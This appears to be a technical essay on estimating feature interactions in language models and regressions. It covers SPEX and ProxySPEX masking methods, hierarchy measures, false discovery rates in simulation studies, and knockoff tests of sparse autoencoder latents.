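Requiring main effects excludes many false interactions, but it also excludes real ones between features that do little on their own. How much a researcher loses depends on how language models combine the parts of an input, which she can measure by deleting words from a prompt and running the model again. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers, whose methods work this way, report that important interactions are few and usually come with their main effects. However, whether an interaction has main effects depends on how she codes the presence of a word.

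### Masked queries and the Fourier transform

A masked query runs a model on an input after removing or replacing some parts of the input, which may be words, sentences or image patches. Let $S$ be the set of parts kept, and $f(S)$ the model's output, such as its score for "positive" on a film review. An input with $n$ parts has $2^n$ masked versions.

All these queries are versions of one input, so the results describe how the model handles that input, not prompts in general. But the researcher controls the design and can flip a coin to decide whether to keep or mask each word. The presence of one word is then independent of the others, so an unrecorded variable can't produce a false interaction as it did for prompts collected from users.

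Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, describe $f$ by its Fourier transform over subsets:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S), \qquad f(S) = \sum_{T}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

This is a regression in which word $i$ is coded as $z_i = -1$ if the researcher keeps it and $z_i = 1$ if she masks it. Then $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$ is the product of the $z_i$ for the words in $T$, and $F(T)$ is the coefficient of that product. $F(\emptyset)$ is the average output, $F(\{i\})$ is the main effect of word $i$, and $F(\{i,j\})$ is the interaction between words $i$ and $j$. These products are uncorrelated over all $2^n$ masks, so each coefficient is an average of the outputs with plus or minus signs.

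### AND and XOR in two codings

Suppose a model refuses a prompt only if it contains both "poison" and "fiction", a function called AND. The phrase "never fails to impress", from a film review used as an example in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), could involve a different function. Masking "never" turns the score from positive to negative. Suppose masking "fails" does the same, and masking both words makes the score positive again. The score is then negative when exactly one of the two words remains, which is XOR, or "exclusive or".

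The table shows both functions in two codings, where $x_i = 1$ for a kept word and 0 for a masked one, and $x_i = (1-z_i)/2$. XOR equals 1 when exactly one word is kept.

| Function | 0/1 coding | ±1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| AND | $x_1x_2$ | $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 z_1 - \tfrac14 z_2 + \tfrac14 z_1z_2$ |
| XOR | $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ | $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 z_1z_2$ |

In the ±1 coding, AND has main effects as large as its interaction, while XOR has no main effects. In the 0/1 coding, XOR has main effects and AND has none. The model's behaviour is the same under both codings, so hierarchy, meaning whether interactions come with their main effects, depends on both the function and the coding.

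In the 0/1 coding, whether AND has main effects even depends on which state gets the 1. If $a_i = 1$ marks a masked word, AND becomes $1 - a_1 - a_2 + a_1a_2$, which does have main effects. The same swap in the ±1 coding changes only the signs of some coefficients.

The main effects also differ between the two codings. In the 0/1 coding, where 1 marks a kept word, a main effect is the change in output from adding the word to a fully masked input. In the ±1 coding, $-2F(\{i\})$ is the average change from adding word $i$ over every subset of the other words. Kang and colleagues prefer the ±1 coding because it is less sensitive to noise. In the 0/1 coding, the coefficient of a five-word product adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent noise gives it 32 times the variance of a single output. In the ±1 coding, each Fourier coefficient averages over all the queries.

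Sparsity also depends on the coding. An AND of five words is one term in the 0/1 coding but 32 terms of equal size in the ±1 coding, one for each subset of the words. A model that computed only this function would look perfectly hierarchical in the ±1 coding, even though its output is zero unless all five words are present.

### SPEX

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that most Fourier coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones involve few words. It does not assume hierarchy. An input of 466 words has about 180 billion sets of five words, and SPEX avoids listing them by choosing its masks in a structured way:

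1. It picks 256 masks by a random linear rule and computes the Fourier transform of their outputs. This gives 256 sums, or bins, and the rule assigns each coefficient $F(T)$ to one of them. If few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the 256 queries after switching a fixed group of words from kept to masked or back. The switch reverses the sign of $F(T)$ if $T$ contains an odd number of words from the group, so each repetition answers one yes-or-no question about which words are in $T$.
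3. An error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications determines the groups. With 466 words, 45 such answers identify any set of up to five. If the set has three words, the code can tolerate two wrong answers.
4. It subtracts each coefficient it has identified from the bins and tries again, since a bin that contained two large coefficients may now contain one.

SPEX does this with three random rules, because coefficients that share a bin under one rule usually fall in separate bins under another. An input of 216 to 466 words takes 3 × 256 × 46 = 35,328 queries, where 46 is the number of versions of the masks (the original and 45 switched ones). An input of 974 to 1,992 words takes 43,008, because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the length.

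A bin containing only noise should rarely produce a false interaction. If its 45 signs were random, the simplest decoder would match about one in 120 sign patterns to some set of words, and only one in 256 of those sets would belong in that bin. Bins that contain several moderate coefficients are more likely to cause errors. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work and report no error rate.

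They report faithfulness, which is the share of the variance in the model's output over random masks that the recovered terms predict:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat f(S)-f(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(f(S)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the sum of the recovered terms and $\bar f$ is the average output. The table compares SPEX with the better of two methods that give each part only a main effect. The film-review model was DistilBERT, a small classifier, and the question-answering model was Llama-3.2-3B.

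| Task | Length of input | Terms SPEX found | R², SPEX | R², main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 100 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a paragraph | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions across articles | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Interactions improve the prediction in every row, but main effects account for most of what SPEX can predict. For questions about a paragraph, about half the variance is still unexplained. Either the output depends on many small terms, contrary to the sparsity assumption, or SPEX missed some large ones.

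### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries are expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by relying on hierarchy as well as sparsity:

1. It draws random masks and queries the model on each. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n\log_2 n$ masks, which for 256 words means up to 16,384.
2. It fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are a long series of small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones.
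3. It computes the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly and keeps the largest.
4. Optionally, it re-estimates the coefficients it has kept by regression on the same queries, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

The third step works upwards from the leaves of each tree. Suppose a tree splits on word $i$, and a set $T$ has coefficient $v_0$ in the branch where the word is masked and $v_1$ in the branch where it is kept. Combining the branches gives $T$ a coefficient of $(v_0+v_1)/2$, and gives $T$ with word $i$ added a coefficient of $(v_0-v_1)/2$. For a tree that outputs 1 only when both "poison" and "fiction" remain, the lower split gives ½ and −½. The upper split turns these into ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, as in the AND row of the earlier table.

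A branch that tests several words contributes to every subset of those words. The extracted terms therefore tend to be hierarchical even if the model's own terms are not, so hierarchy in ProxySPEX's output is weak evidence of hierarchy in the model.

Trees also depend on hierarchy to find interactions. The fitting algorithm chooses each split for its immediate gain, and with the XOR of two words, splitting on either word gains nothing until the tree has split on the other. Butler and colleagues simulated functions made of ten random five-word terms without any of the terms' subsets, and boosted trees did poorly on them. When the functions also included all the subsets, boosted trees did much better than a lasso, random forests or neural networks.

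On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. On a conference poster, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues report that, at three levels of faithfulness for each task, it needed 12.8, 10.6 and 8.6 times fewer queries for reviews, and 8.9, 9.0 and 6.7 times fewer for captions. It ran only about three times faster on reviews and about five times faster on captions. Keeping only about 200 coefficients lost almost no faithfulness. Across these two tasks and two question-answering tasks, ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso with main effects alone.

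These results show that the trees predict masked outputs efficiently. This is only indirect evidence for hierarchy, so Butler and colleagues also measured hierarchy itself.

### The direct subset rate

Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the $k$ sets with the largest Fourier coefficients. The direct subset rate is

$$\mathrm{DSR}(f,k) = \frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}$$

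The rate is the average score of the terms on the list. A term's score is the share of the sets formed by removing one word from it that are also on the list. The empty set scores 1. For example, if the list is the empty set, $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, the last term scores ½ because $\{3\}$ is missing, and the rate is 7/8.

Butler and colleagues took 20 inputs from the review and caption tasks and ran SPEX on them until R² exceeded 0.9. SPEX was a sensible choice because, unlike trees, it does not favour hierarchical terms. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length.

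That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because single-word terms can inflate it. A single-word term scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list, and the empty set nearly always is, because its coefficient is the average output. A list made up mostly of single words therefore scores highly whatever its interactions are like. Butler and colleagues also report two other measures. The staircase rate is the share of terms that can be built up one word at a time without leaving the list. For a pair, this condition is weak hierarchy. The strong hierarchy rate is the share of terms whose subsets are all on the list. The table applies all three measures to invented lists of 100 terms.

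| List, in addition to the empty set | Direct subset rate | Staircase rate | Strong hierarchy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 single words, 29 pairs with one main effect each | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 80 single words, 19 pairs with no main effects | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 30 single words, 69 pairs with both main effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A list can thus have a direct subset rate above 80% even if none of its interactions comes with a main effect. The other measures are more informative. Butler and colleagues found a staircase rate of nearly 100%, which rules out the second list. They also found that the strong hierarchy rate fell somewhat as the lists grew longer.

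Even a staircase rate near 100% can occur by chance if most of the main effects are on the list. The captioned images had only 60 to 85 parts each. Suppose an image has 72 parts, and the top 200 terms are the empty set, 64 main effects and 135 pairs chosen at random, regardless of the main effects. The expected rates are then 0.93, 0.99 and 0.86. Film reviews are a better test because they had 256 to 512 words. With 300 words, 70 main effects and 29 random pairs, the expected staircase rate is only 0.83, so a rate near 100% would be good evidence of weak hierarchy.

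The evidence is narrow. It comes from DistilBERT, which classifies reviews, and CLIP, which matches images with text in the caption task. Neither is a chat model that could refuse a request. Both measurements also use the ±1 coding, in which any AND is hierarchical, so they may show only that these models respond to words occurring together more often than they compute XOR.

The result also would not carry over to a regression on collected prompts. Random masking keeps each word in half the queries, but many features of collected prompts are rare, and an interaction between rare features adds little to their main effects. The same model could therefore satisfy hierarchy in a masking experiment and appear to violate it in a sample of user prompts.

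### Work from 2026

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the largest 3% or 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's outputs on every masked version of an input with little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a small set of strong AND and OR interactions dominates the predictions of language models. An AND interaction is a single term in this representation, so a model can be sparse in these terms without being hierarchical.

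*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also summarises conditions under which earlier theory predicts such sparsity. One is that the average output falls steadily as more of the input is masked. A model that computed only the XOR of two words would violate this condition, because its output is 0 with both words, 1 with only one and 0 with neither, whereas a model that computed their AND would satisfy it. Models that meet the condition are therefore less likely to contain interactions with no main effects in the ±1 coding.

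In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared estimated interactions with their exact values, which is a stricter test than predicting outputs. They point out that ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees, which may differ from those of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, can add an estimate of the interactions in the part of the model's output that the trees fail to predict. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

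In their tests, a regression on low-order products was competitive with trees, and sometimes better, when the number of candidates was manageable. Such a regression does not need hierarchy to find an interaction, so the main advantage of trees may be that they scale to long inputs. Adding the correction also makes it harder to get a short list, because it gives almost every candidate a nonzero value.

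*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on a single interaction. GPT-4o mini answered a trivial variant of the trolley problem correctly only 8% of the time. SPEX attributed the errors to an interaction of four words ("trolley" twice, "pulling" and "lever"). Replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero.

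This confirms that the four words matter together, but not that they form a four-way interaction. "Pulling" and "lever" might have been enough by themselves. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing all 16 combinations of original words and synonyms. The case also shows that a word's main effect depends on how one removes it. A method that scores each word separately had ranked "trolley" as the main cause of the errors, yet replacing it with a synonym changed little.

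### High faithfulness with many false terms

SPEX and ProxySPEX are judged by R², which does not limit the share of false terms. Because the Fourier columns are uncorrelated over all masks, R² can be written in terms of the coefficients:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_T\bigl(\hat F(T)-F(T)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{T\ne\emptyset}F(T)^2}$$

Each false term adds only the square of its estimated coefficient to the squared error. Suppose a model has 20 real terms with coefficients of 1, and a method estimates them perfectly but adds 180 false terms with coefficients of 0.03. The total squared error is 180 × 0.0009 = 0.162, so R² is 1 − 0.162/20, or 0.992, although the false discovery proportion is 90%. A method that found only ten of the real terms would have no false discoveries but an R² of 0.5.

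Good predictions from 200 coefficients therefore do not show that 200 interactions are real. Hardly any coefficient in a trained network will be exactly zero, so the researcher also has to choose a minimum size below which a term counts as false.

Small false terms can arise even when the model's outputs contain no noise, because the researcher sees only a sample of the masks. For example, she might fit a review of 256 words using 16,384 random masks and get an R² of 0.8. If she estimates each remaining pair from the unexplained 20% of the variance, a null coefficient has a standard error of about 0.0035, in units of the output's standard deviation. The largest of the estimates for 32,640 null pairs would typically be about 0.015. Including a hundred false terms of that size would lower R² by only about 0.02.

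R² also gives almost no weight to the original input. Random masks of a 300-word review keep about 150 words, and practically never all 300. An AND of ten words is true in only one mask in 1,024, so it adds little to the variance even if it determines the model's answer to the full text. The finding that important interactions involve few words is therefore partly a result of measuring importance with R² over random masks.

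Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on questions for which people had marked the sentences needed to answer, which comes closer to giving an error rate. They measured how much of SPEX's top ten interactions consisted of marked sentences, and SPEX did better than two other interaction methods. But this measure only counts marked sentences, so a pair of them would score perfectly even if their effects simply added together, with no interaction.

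A researcher can control the error rate by testing the shortlisted sets on fresh random masks. For each set $T$, she subtracts $\hat f$'s prediction from each new output, multiplies the difference by $(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$, averages over the masks and adds $\hat F(T)$. This gives an unbiased estimate of $F(T)$ and a standard error, so she can test whether the effect exceeds her minimum size. With 200 terms, 10,000 masks and an R² of 0.8, an estimate is significant at the 5% level after Bonferroni correction if it exceeds the minimum by about 0.016 standard deviations of the output. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test masks per input to measure R², so this test would have required no further queries.

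## How many false interactions the regression methods select in simulations

Statisticians can count the false interactions a method selects in a simulation, because they decide which interactions are real. They can't do this with real data, where the true interactions are unknown. The counts depend heavily on the simulation's design, and statisticians mostly test their own methods on designs they chose.

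### Four designs

The table describes four simulation studies, each run by the team that proposed the method in the first row. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the true response divided by the variance of the noise.

| | Bien and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Echarghaoui and Tibshirani | Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method proposed | hierNet | sprinter | uniPairs | Inherited local shrinkage |
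| Observations | 100 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 30 |
| Variables | 30 | 400 | 80 to 400 | Fewer than 30 terms in all |
| Correlation of neighbouring variables | Not stated | 0.5 | 0 to almost 1 | Not stated |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.5 for main effects, 1 for interactions | 0.25 to 25 | 0.5, 1 or 3 | 4 |
| Real interactions obey hierarchy | In one structure of three | In one of four (weak only) | In one of four (weak only) | Always |
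| How they tuned their method | Lowest true prediction error | Cross-validation | Cross-validation | Fixed cutoff |
| Reported for interactions | Power and specificity | Neither | False discovery proportion and power | Rates for all terms together |

Bien and colleagues chose the penalty with the lowest true prediction error, which requires knowing the true response. This avoids the randomness of cross-validation but still tunes the penalty for prediction. They plotted power against specificity, the share of null pairs that a method leaves out. Even when specificity is high, most of the pairs a method selects can be false. If 20 of 435 pairs are real and a method finds ten of them with a specificity of 95%, it also selects about 21 of the 415 null pairs, so about two thirds of its selections are false.

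Yu and colleagues reported only prediction error and computing time. sprinter predicted better than its competitors in every structure except the one with only linear main effects, where the 400 irrelevant squares in its first step added noise. In another simulation, they arranged 63 binary features in a tree, so that a feature is present whenever any feature below it is. The product of a feature and one above it is then identical to the lower feature, as with rifles and weapons, so a false discovery proportion would mean little for such pairs.

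### The measured rates

The next table gives the average false discovery proportion and power. Only rows from the same simulation are comparable. The figures in the second group cover main effects, squares and products together, so they are not error rates for interactions.

| Method | Terms counted | False discovery proportion | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Echarghaoui and Tibshirani** | | | |
| uniPairs, normalized gap rule | Interactions | 20% | 19% |
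| uniPairs-2stage, normalized gap rule | Interactions | 19% | 19% |
| uniPairs, raw gap rule | Interactions | 60% | 20% |
| uniPairs-2stage, raw gap rule | Interactions | 59% | 20% |
| glinternet | Interactions | 71% | 49% |
| sprinter | Interactions | 91% | 6% |
| **Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez** | | | |
| Inherited local shrinkage | All terms | 24% | 89% |
| Griffin and Brown's hierarchical prior | All terms | 24% | 72% |
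| Horseshoe prior, no hierarchy | All terms | 33% | 85% |
| hierNet | All terms | 37% | 98% |

The first group comes from 18,000 datasets. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani simulated 40 datasets for each combination of five structures, three signal-to-noise ratios, five correlations and six sample sizes. Most structures had six main effects and six interactions, but one had no main effects and another had no interactions. They left out hierNet because it was too slow.

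Pooling makes the averages hard to interpret. In the structure without interactions, every selected pair is a false discovery. In another fifth of the datasets, the correlation was just below 1, so the variables were nearly identical and no method could have told which pairs really interacted.

The normalized gap rule can return an empty list, which presumably counts as a false discovery proportion of zero and helps the rule look far better than the raw one. uniPairs with this rule selected 5.38 interactions per dataset on average. Since there were six real interactions and power was 19%, at most about 1.1 of these were real on average. At least 79% of all interactions selected across the simulation were therefore false, compared with at least 70% for the raw rule. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani explain that the rule's threshold is rarely exceeded but occasionally admits a very large set. The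 average false discovery proportion of about a fifth is therefore not a reliable guide to how much of a long list is false.

glinternet's figures are stranger. It selected 6,158 interactions on average, of which at most six could be real. A list like that is more than 99.9% false, so an average of 71% is possible only if glinternet selected few interactions, or none, in many other datasets. The large counts are also suspicious in themselves. An exact solution to a group lasso usually has no more active groups than there are observations, and no dataset had more than 1,000. The algorithm may have stopped before reaching the solution, or the counts may include negligible coefficients. The description of the simulation does not state how glinternet's penalty was chosen, so the 71% is weak evidence about a carefully tuned version.

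sprinter had the highest false discovery proportion and the lowest power, yet it predicted well. Its average R² on new data was 0.34, compared with 0.35 for glinternet and 0.30 to 0.33 for the four versions of uniPairs. (Noise limits the best possible average to 0.53.) Correlated variables may partly explain this. When neighbouring variables have a correlation of 0.8, the products $x_1x_3$ and $x_1x_4$ have a correlation of about 0.85. A method that selects the wrong one loses little accuracy but makes a false discovery and misses a real interaction.

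The simulation design affects the ranking in other ways. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani took the design from the sprinter paper but left out the squared effects, which removes a common source of false interactions. Their variables are also Gaussian with mean zero, so products are uncorrelated with main effects. sprinter's preference for main effects therefore helps little here, though it could matter a lot for binary prompt features. On the other hand, they count errors under the joint definition of an interaction, which works against their own method, uniPairs, because it screens for local interactions.

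### What hierarchy gains when it is true

The clearest comparison is between the horseshoe, a Bayesian prior that shrinks small coefficients strongly and large ones very little, and inherited local shrinkage, which adds a hierarchy constraint to the same prior. Schultz and Taylor-Rodriguez applied the same selection cutoff to both. In 500 datasets where strong hierarchy held, the constraint lowered the FDR from 33% to 24% and raised power from 85% to 89%.

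These rates look good partly because about half of the candidate terms were real, as the reported accuracy implies. Searches for interactions usually have far more null candidates. If only one candidate in ten were real, and each method kept the same power and selected the same share of null terms, the FDR would be 74% with hierarchy and 82% without it.

hierNet also enforces strong hierarchy, but it had the highest FDR in that simulation as well as the highest power. It selected 57% of the null terms, compared with 28% for inherited local shrinkage. The difference probably reflects the cutoffs more than the hierarchy rule, since a smaller penalty on hierNet would raise both rates and a larger one would lower them.

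Results for interactions alone are less encouraging. In Haris and colleagues' simulation, where the true model obeyed strong hierarchy, hierNet's false discovery rate was about 82%, no lower than the all-pairs lasso's. Bien and colleagues found that methods that enforce hierarchy predicted best when the true model was hierarchical, but a method can predict better and still select just as high a proportion of false interactions.

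Data with only main effects also satisfy hierarchy. On such data, hierNet predicted better than the all-pairs lasso in Bien and colleagues' simulation because hierNet favours main effects. But in Adetunji and Obeng-Gyasi's simulation with linear main effects and no interactions, hierNet selected more false pairs than the all-pairs lasso, whose FDR for interactions was already 82.8%.

### What hierarchy costs when it is false

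Echarghaoui and Tibshirani list which variables have main effects and which pairs interact, so we can work out how many real interactions each rule would permit. The table assumes that a method has found exactly the real main effects.

| Structure | Permitted by strong hierarchy | Permitted by weak hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly hierarchical | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mixed | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Interactions only between variables without main effects | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
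| No main effects at all | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Across the four structures, strong hierarchy permits 17% of the real interactions and weak hierarchy permits 42%. glinternet enforces strong hierarchy but found 49% of the real interactions, which was possible only because it included false main effects that allowed more interactions into the model. It selected 69 main effects on average, although no dataset had more than six real ones.

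hierNet can escape the limit in the same way, but it finds fewer such interactions than the all-pairs lasso. When the real interactions involved only variables without main effects, it nevertheless predicted better in Bien and colleagues' simulation, because the all-pairs lasso had trouble picking out the real main effects among 435 products, and main effects carried most of the signal. When the data contained no main effects, the all-pairs lasso both found more interactions and predicted better.

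In both cases, stepwise regression with hierarchy, which chooses main effects first, predicted only about as well as a model with no interactions. A researcher who suspects that rare feature combinations trigger refusals therefore has a strong reason to avoid this method.

None of these results measures how much assuming hierarchy changes the FDR when that assumption is false. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani's averages combine all the structures, and glinternet differs from the other methods in much more than its hierarchy rule.

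### How far tuning for prediction raises the share of false interactions

None of the four studies tunes the same method on the same data both for prediction and for an error rate, but a calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect's size.

Suppose that 435 products are uncorrelated and ten are real, each with an expected t-statistic of 5. Let $t$ be the lasso's penalty in standard errors, which sets both the shrinkage and the cutoff for selection. In units of the squared standard error, the total expected squared error of the coefficients is approximately

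$$850\left[(1+t^2)\,\Phi(-t) - t\,\varphi(t)\right] + 10\,(1+t^2)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal. The first part comes from null products that survive. The second comes from the real products, and it grows with $t$ because the lasso shrinks them too. The approximation is accurate when $t$ is well below 5, and the table uses the exact values.

| Cutoff $t$ | False products expected | Real products expected | Share false | Squared error |
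|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7, best for prediction | 38 | 10.0 | 79% | 50 |
| 3.0 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 10% | 99 |
| 3.86, Bonferroni at 5% | 0.05 | 8.7 | 0.5% | 152 |

In this example, tuning for prediction raises the share of false interactions from 10% to 79% but increases power by only two percentage points. Cross-validation would tend to choose a cutoff near 1.7 because a cutoff of 3 doubles the squared error.

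The shrinkage causes this, rather than prediction itself. If the researcher refits the selected products by least squares, their coefficients no longer shrink as the cutoff rises. The cutoff that predicts best is then about 3.3, and about 4% of the selected products are false. The gain would be smaller if the products were correlated, or if some real interactions were weak, because a stricter cutoff would then miss more of them.

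The simulations are consistent with this calculation. Haris and colleagues measured their high FDR before any refitting. uniPairs also ends with a lasso tuned by cross-validation, whichever gap rule it uses to screen the pairs. With the raw rule, the false discovery proportion after the lasso averaged 60%. Switching to the normalized rule lowered this to 20% without changing the average R² of 0.30, so the difference was almost undetectable from prediction error. In uniPairs-2stage, the same change reduced R² from 0.33 to 0.30.

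### The HIV drug-resistance data

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani also applied uniPairs and uniPairs-2stage to 1,005 samples of HIV. The response was the logarithm of the virus's susceptibility to a drug, and the features were whether the virus had a mutation at each of 211 sites. They kept the 69 sites that were mutated in at least 5% of samples, which gives 2,346 pairs. Each method selected 24 main effects, and both selected the same four pairs.

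Both versions first apply the same screen to the same response and differ mainly in how they fit the pairs that pass it. Their agreement is therefore not independent confirmation.

They then compared the methods on 50 random splits into training and test data. uniPairs had a slightly higher prediction error than glinternet, but it selected far fewer interactions and its selections varied less between splits. Neither result shows that a smaller share of its selected interactions are false. A shorter list can contain a larger share of false interactions, and a false interaction can be stable across splits, for example if the product of two mutations acts as a proxy for a third.

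Echarghaoui and Tibshirani also plot the average response for the four combinations of mutations in each selected pair. All four pairs selected by uniPairs show strong interactions, while those selected by glinternet show fairly average ones when measured the same way. This comparison favours uniPairs by construction, because uniPairs selects pairs for their strong interactions in this kind of regression. The four averages also do not adjust for the other 67 mutations.

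Interactions between rare mutations are also hard to estimate. If two independent mutations each occur in 5% of the 1,005 viruses, only two or three viruses should have both. The estimate of their interaction then depends almost entirely on those few viruses, and any other mutations in them can distort it.

An earlier analysis gives some reason to doubt that these data contain interactions. Bien and colleagues studied resistance to six drugs of the same class, using 784 to 1,073 samples for each drug. They compared the all-pairs lasso, the weak version of hierNet and a lasso with main effects only, averaging over 20 random splits. No method had the lowest prediction error for every drug, and they acknowledge that main effects alone appeared to be the best choice for several. A few interactions could still be real but improve prediction too little to notice. One could test this directly by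 engineering viruses with neither mutation, each one alone and both, and measuring their susceptibility to the drug.

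## Interactions among activations

A researcher can check directly whether two parts of a neural network interact by switching parts off and rerunning the network, which is much easier than engineering a virus with chosen mutations. Deciding which pairs to check is harder, because activations are worse regressors than prompt features.

### Neurons, attention heads and latents

A neuron is a single number that a layer computes from its inputs. An attention head is one of several components in each layer that move information between positions in a text. A latent is one item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and its activation measures how strongly that item contributes.

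There are many latents, and they are correlated because the same text tends to activate several together. Each is also zero on most sentences. If two independent latents each fire on 1% of 4,096 sentences, they fire together on 0.4 sentences on average. For about two-thirds of such pairs, the product is zero on every sentence, so no method can estimate the interaction.

The latents are also estimates, and whether an effect counts as an interaction can depend on the dictionary. If a dictionary has separate latents for poisons and crime fiction, a model's refusal of the combination is an interaction, but the same refusal is a main effect in a dictionary with a single latent for crime fiction about poisons. A convincing latent may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025)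 trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well as those from trained models on automated measures of interpretability and on how well they rebuilt the activations.

### A knockoff test of latents

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used model-X knockoffs to select latents from Pythia-70M, a small open model. The response variable was the positive or negative label of a sentence from a film review. Of 32,768 latents in one layer, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation over 4,096 sentences, then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to these latents and their knockoffs. At a target FDR of 10%, the method selected 129 latents.

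Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 carry information about sentiment and the rest do not. The method can miss weak effects, so its results don't show that the rest carry none. He also suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 are false, but an FDR guarantee does not limit the proportion that are false in a single list.

Two of the supporting results are weaker evidence than they appear. The selected latents' average knockoff statistic was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the rejected latents' statistics, but the method selected them for having large statistics. If all 512 statistics were normal noise around zero, the top quarter would still give a ratio of about 2. The classifier labelled 77.4% of its training sentences correctly, which is also weak evidence if it used all 1,024 columns, as the main text states (a figure caption mentions only the selected latents).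 An unpenalised linear classifier fitted to 1,024 columns of noise would get about 72% of 4,096 training labels right.

The knockoff comparison is more persuasive. The threshold could allow 129 selections only if at most 11 latents had equally large negative statistics. If the knockoffs are valid, chance would produce similar numbers of large positive and large negative statistics.

That condition is doubtful, because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the latents were Gaussian. The third-ranked latent fires on 5.2% of sentences and is zero on the rest, whereas a Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero. Suppose sentiment depends on whether latent A fires, not on how strongly, and latent B tends to fire on the same sentences. Given A, B provides no further information about sentiment, so B is null. But a regression on A's strength fits the effect imperfectly, and adding B can improve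 the fit. B's knockoff matches B's correlations but not its pattern of zeros, so it improves the fit less. The method then tends to select B, even though B is null.

Nobody knows how often this happened, because the study used one random seed and had no latents known to be null. A researcher could check by choosing 50 of the 512 latents, simulating labels from those alone, and counting how many others the method selects. Repeating the analysis with new knockoffs would show how much the list depends on the seed.

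### Associated with the label, or used by the model

Enkhbayar's study used the dataset's label as the response variable, not Pythia's own output. A "real" latent is therefore one that helps predict whether a review is positive, even if the model doesn't use it. Enkhbayar acknowledges that such an association need not be causal.

A latent's association with a model's answers can differ greatly from its effect on them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ranked latents in Gemma-2-9B by their association with its answers and selected 39 for one task with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. They removed latents one at a time while the model completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example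 afterwards for its contrast, but their aggregate results agree. Across four models, predictions from the network's gradients had the right sign for 91–97% of removals that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions from a linear regression on the latent's activation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) also reports that latents with clear descriptions can have weak or unexpected effects on the output. An accurate false discovery rate for associations therefore cannot be used to estimate how often claims about what the model uses are wrong.

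The knockoff study also tested only main effects. The 512 latents form 130,816 pairs, and fixed-design knockoffs for all the latents and their products would require at least 262,656 sentences. Testing only pairs of the 129 selected latents would reduce the number of pairs to 8,256, but this assumes strong hierarchy. The study had also kept only the most active latents, which excluded the rare ones, whose interactions are the least likely to produce detectable main effects.

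### Removing latents in groups

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured interactions by intervention. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and position, removed the contributions of random subsets of these latents, and recorded the effect on the output. They fitted regressions to 256 subsets and tested them on another 128. The study covered three models and six behaviours.

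Main effects alone predicted the order of the unseen subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding all 120 pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Pairs mattered more in an experiment that combined several latents to steer a model's answers, where they raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

The improvement in prediction is good evidence that some pairs interact, but it does not identify which ones. For a single prompt, a researcher could run all 65,536 subsets of the 16 most active latents and calculate every interaction exactly, but would then need to choose a minimum size for an interaction to count. Generalising to other prompts is harder because their 16 most active latents will usually be different.

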